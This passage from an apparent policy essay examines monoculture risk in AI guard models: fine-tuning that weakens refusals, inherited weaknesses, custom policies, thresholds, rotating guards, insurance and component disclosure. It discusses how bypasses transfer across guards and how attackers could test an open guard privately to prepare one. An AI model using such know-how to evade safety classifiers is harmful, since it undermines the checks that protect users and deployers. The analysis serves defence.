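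The test was small, and it scored refusals by looking for keywords. The training examples also taught the guards to follow instructions rather than classify text, so a deployer who trains on properly labelled safety data should expect a much better result. Hossain and colleagues prevented most of the damage to Granite Guardian by adding a training penalty for blurring that separation, which brought refusals back to 75%. Their experiment is still a good reason to rerun safety tests after any fine-tuning, even on data that looks harmless.

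Fine-tuning also tends to leave part of the shared weakness in place. Across more than 20,000 comparisons, *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) found that image classifiers built on a public base model had weaknesses that outsiders could find from the base model alone. *SW-ProxyCE* (2026) similarly concludes that, for models that interpret brain signals, keeping the fine-tuned version private did not remove the risk from its public base model. *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a language model to classify security threats mostly sharpened structure the base model already had, but also created new weaknesses that standard tests missed.

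These findings suggest that a fine-tuned guard will inherit some flaws and have some of its own, though they don't come from tests of whether bypasses for Llama Guard also work on private models fine-tuned from it. Attackers at least have to find the new flaws separately, so those flaws don't make a bypass for the parent work on more guards.

#### Custom policies

*OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a system in which each request can specify its own unsafe categories and threshold without retraining the model. A bank can focus on fraud and leaked data, and a site for fiction writers can turn off the politics filter, but both use the same model weights.

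How much the verdicts differ depends on whether the guard follows the policy. *LPG* (2026) tested this on unsafe examples by deleting only the rule that each one broke, so that the correct verdict became "safe". DynaGuard-8B, a guard made for custom policies, changed its verdict to "safe" in only 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a general model half its size, did so in 64%, or 82% when it reasoned before answering. The policy did have some effect on DynaGuard-8B, which defaulted to "safe" when the whole policy was missing. But when only the relevant rule was missing, it usually still flagged the text.

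Two deployers with different policies may therefore get more similar verdicts than their policies imply. The problem could be worse for guards that learned only one list of hazards. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) notes that the makers of Llama Guard trained and tested each version within a single fixed list. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for custom policies, treats it as an open question whether guards can apply them reliably.

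A new rule can still help a guard detect content that its existing rules don't cover, but it is much less likely to help when a rule already covers the content and the guard fails to detect an altered form of it.

#### Thresholds

Deployers can change how many harmful inputs they miss by setting different thresholds, but guards with identical weights rank inputs in the same order. Any harmful input that gets past the strictest threshold therefore gets past all the others. If one deployer misses 12% of harmful inputs and another misses 20%, 12% get past both, compared with 2.4% if the guards' errors were independent.

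#### Rotation

An application could pick one of several guards at random for each request. *Guardians and Offenders* (2025), a survey of safety methods, describes a 2023 proposal to choose at random among several models that answer the user, with a new choice for each answer. The researchers reported that this cut the success rate of attacks from 37.5% to zero, but the result may not hold for guards or against today's attacks.

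Rotating between guards changes the odds that each attempt succeeds but doesn't fix any guard's failures. If an application picks randomly between two guards for each attempt, a bypass for one of them works half the time, and an attacker who can try three times succeeds 87.5% of the time. The application also becomes vulnerable, at least some of the time, to bypasses for either guard. If every application rotates between the same two guards, one bypass can work against all those applications.

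Rotation works better with a limit on failed attempts. *Gandalf the Red* (2025) studied a rule that ends a user's session after a set number of flagged messages. Added to several combined defences, a limit of three stopped 75% of the attacks that those defences alone had let through. The limit does not stop a bypass that works the first time, and an attacker can prepare one by testing an open guard in private. Rotation makes such a bypass less certain to work on the first attempt.

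Keeping the guard's name secret doesn't change any of its verdicts. It may slow down an attacker, but outsiders can sometimes recognise an open guard from an application's refusals, so deployers shouldn't count on secrecy for long.

#### Easier switching

Deployers may stay with a guard because replacing it is tedious. In *Introducing any-guardrail*, Mozilla.ai explains that most guards have their own way of preparing the input, running the model and reading the result. Its free tool any-guardrail handles these steps, so a developer can try another guard by changing the guard's name in the code and supplying any settings the new guard needs. At first the tool covered only open guards, but Mozilla.ai planned to add closed services. By 2026, according to Mozilla.ai's *From Evaluation to Guardrails*, developers could also use it to swap guards that take custom policies.

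The tool doesn't change how any guard fails. Its effect on variety depends on how developers use it. If they test several guards on their own traffic, they will probably choose different guards from one another, because a children's game and a law firm receive very different messages. If they all switch to the top guard in the same ranking, easier switching could make the market more concentrated.

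Diversity may be most useful in an emergency. A deployer could use the best available guard every day and keep a second one tested and ready. This would avoid the higher miss rate of a permanent split, and the deployer could switch to the second guard within hours of learning about a bypass. The reserve only helps once somebody has noticed the bypass and told the deployer, and if every deployer keeps the same reserve, they will all rely on the same guard again after switching.

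Replacing the guard may also change fewer verdicts than expected. At a conference session in June 2026, 35 participants used Mozilla.ai's demonstration to compare judges that could search the web with judges that could not. The verdicts agreed 90% of the time, although access to search often changed the evidence behind them. The comparison concerned tools for one type of judge, so it is weak evidence about how two unrelated guards would differ. Developers should still check that changing their guard alters the verdicts they care about.

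### Who would pay

In the example with two guards, the applications that switched guards doubled their miss rate from 10% to 20%. Most of the benefit went to others, since society suffers less when fewer applications fail at once. A single deployer that switches gets almost none of this benefit, because it still relies on one guard that somebody may break. As in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model of hiring, the choice that is best for each firm can leave the group worse off.

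Asking deployers to diversify voluntarily is therefore unlikely to work. A platform has somewhat better incentives, because it deals with the consequences when thousands of its customers fail on the same day. It could split its customers evenly between two guards, but those with the weaker guard could fairly complain, and platforms advertise uniform moderation. A platform could more easily pay to keep a reserve guard ready, since no customer gets worse service while the reserve is unused.

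Public or charitable money could make it easier for applications to use different guards by paying for a second and third guard as good as the leading one. This would help more than funding another guard built from the same base model and training examples. If Cohen and colleagues' argument applies to guards, the money may be best spent on new, independently collected data, especially on kinds of attack missing from existing datasets.

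Insurers have perhaps the clearest financial interest in diversity. Suppose an insurer covers the 100 applications from the earlier example, each with a 5% chance of a broken guard, and each broken guard leads to a $1 million claim. If the guards are independent, claims would very rarely exceed $15 million in a year. If all the applications share one guard, the insurer has a 5% chance of paying $100 million, so it needs far more money in reserve. It could reasonably ask which guard each customer runs and charge less to those that don't use the most common one.

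In a paper described in Bolivar's *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re warns that a flaw in a widely used AI model could cause losses in many industries and countries at once. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) reports that one in five insurance professionals in a Gallagher survey said their clients had already had losses linked to AI. Lockton Re, another reinsurance broker, has raised similar concerns about shared AI infrastructure, according to Insurance Business' *AI coverage gaps widen as reinsurers play catchup, Lockton Re warns*.

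So far, insurers seem to be responding mostly through the wording of their policies. The law firm Fenwick describes some insurers clarifying what they cover, and others excluding AI losses broadly or changing how they assess applicants. A broad exclusion protects the insurer from a joint failure but gives the deployer no reason to choose a different guard. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes that the US government prepare to cover catastrophic, correlated AI losses that private insurers can't absorb, and that governments license independent organisations to verify AI systems. Public cover could weaken the incentive to diversify unless it came with conditions on shared components. None of these accounts mentions an insurer that asks about guard models.

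### Rules on shared dependence

The closest existing standard is probably "Heterogeneity", a security control in the catalogue that the US standards agency NIST publishes for information systems. It calls for diverse technologies in components that the organisation selects. But CSF Tools' *SC-29* shows that the control is in none of NIST's standard baselines, not even the one for high-impact systems, so an organisation that follows a baseline doesn't have to adopt it.

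NIST's reasons for caution resemble Schneier's. In its discussion of control SC-29, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SC-29 Mappings*, NIST says diversity protects against failures with a common cause and makes attackers work harder, but can add complexity that leads to mistakes. The control also concerns variety within one organisation, so a company could comply fully by running three different guards even if every competitor ran the same three.

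Disclosure of which models AI systems use has advanced further than limits on relying on the same ones. In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries published guidance on listing an AI system's components. *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), from the French agency ANSSI, presents such a list as a way to make the supply chain easier to trace. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) recommends that the list name every AI model in a system, with its producer, version and lineage. It also recommends including a hash, a short code calculated from the model's files that changes if the files do.

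This is almost exactly the information needed to measure how widely products share the same guards. Matching hashes would show that two products run the same checkpoint, even if one uses a renamed copy. The lineage would show when a company's "own" guard is a fine-tuned Llama Guard. A retailer could ask its two software vendors for their lists and check whether both depend on the same guard.

The guidance states that its elements "are not mandatory", but adds that the law in some countries may already require some of them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026), a memo from a US think tank, suggests ways for policymakers to encourage AI vendors to provide such lists. Neither document limits how many organisations may depend on one component.

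Rules for particular industries might go further in some cases. For example, a financial regulator that monitors how many banks rely on the same cloud company might also learn which of them buy screening from it. It would be less likely to learn about a bank that downloads Llama Guard and runs it on its own computers, because the bank would have no supplier or contract to report for it.

Unless someone collects the ingredients lists, each customer would see only its own vendors' lists, and nobody would see the whole market. Publishing all of them would show deployers how concentrated the market is, but it would also reveal to attackers which guard each application runs. A regulator or an insurers' association could avoid this by collecting the lists in confidence and publishing only each checkpoint's total share. It could also use the lists to warn everyone who runs a guard when somebody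 finds a bypass for it, which would be useful even if no deployer switched guards.
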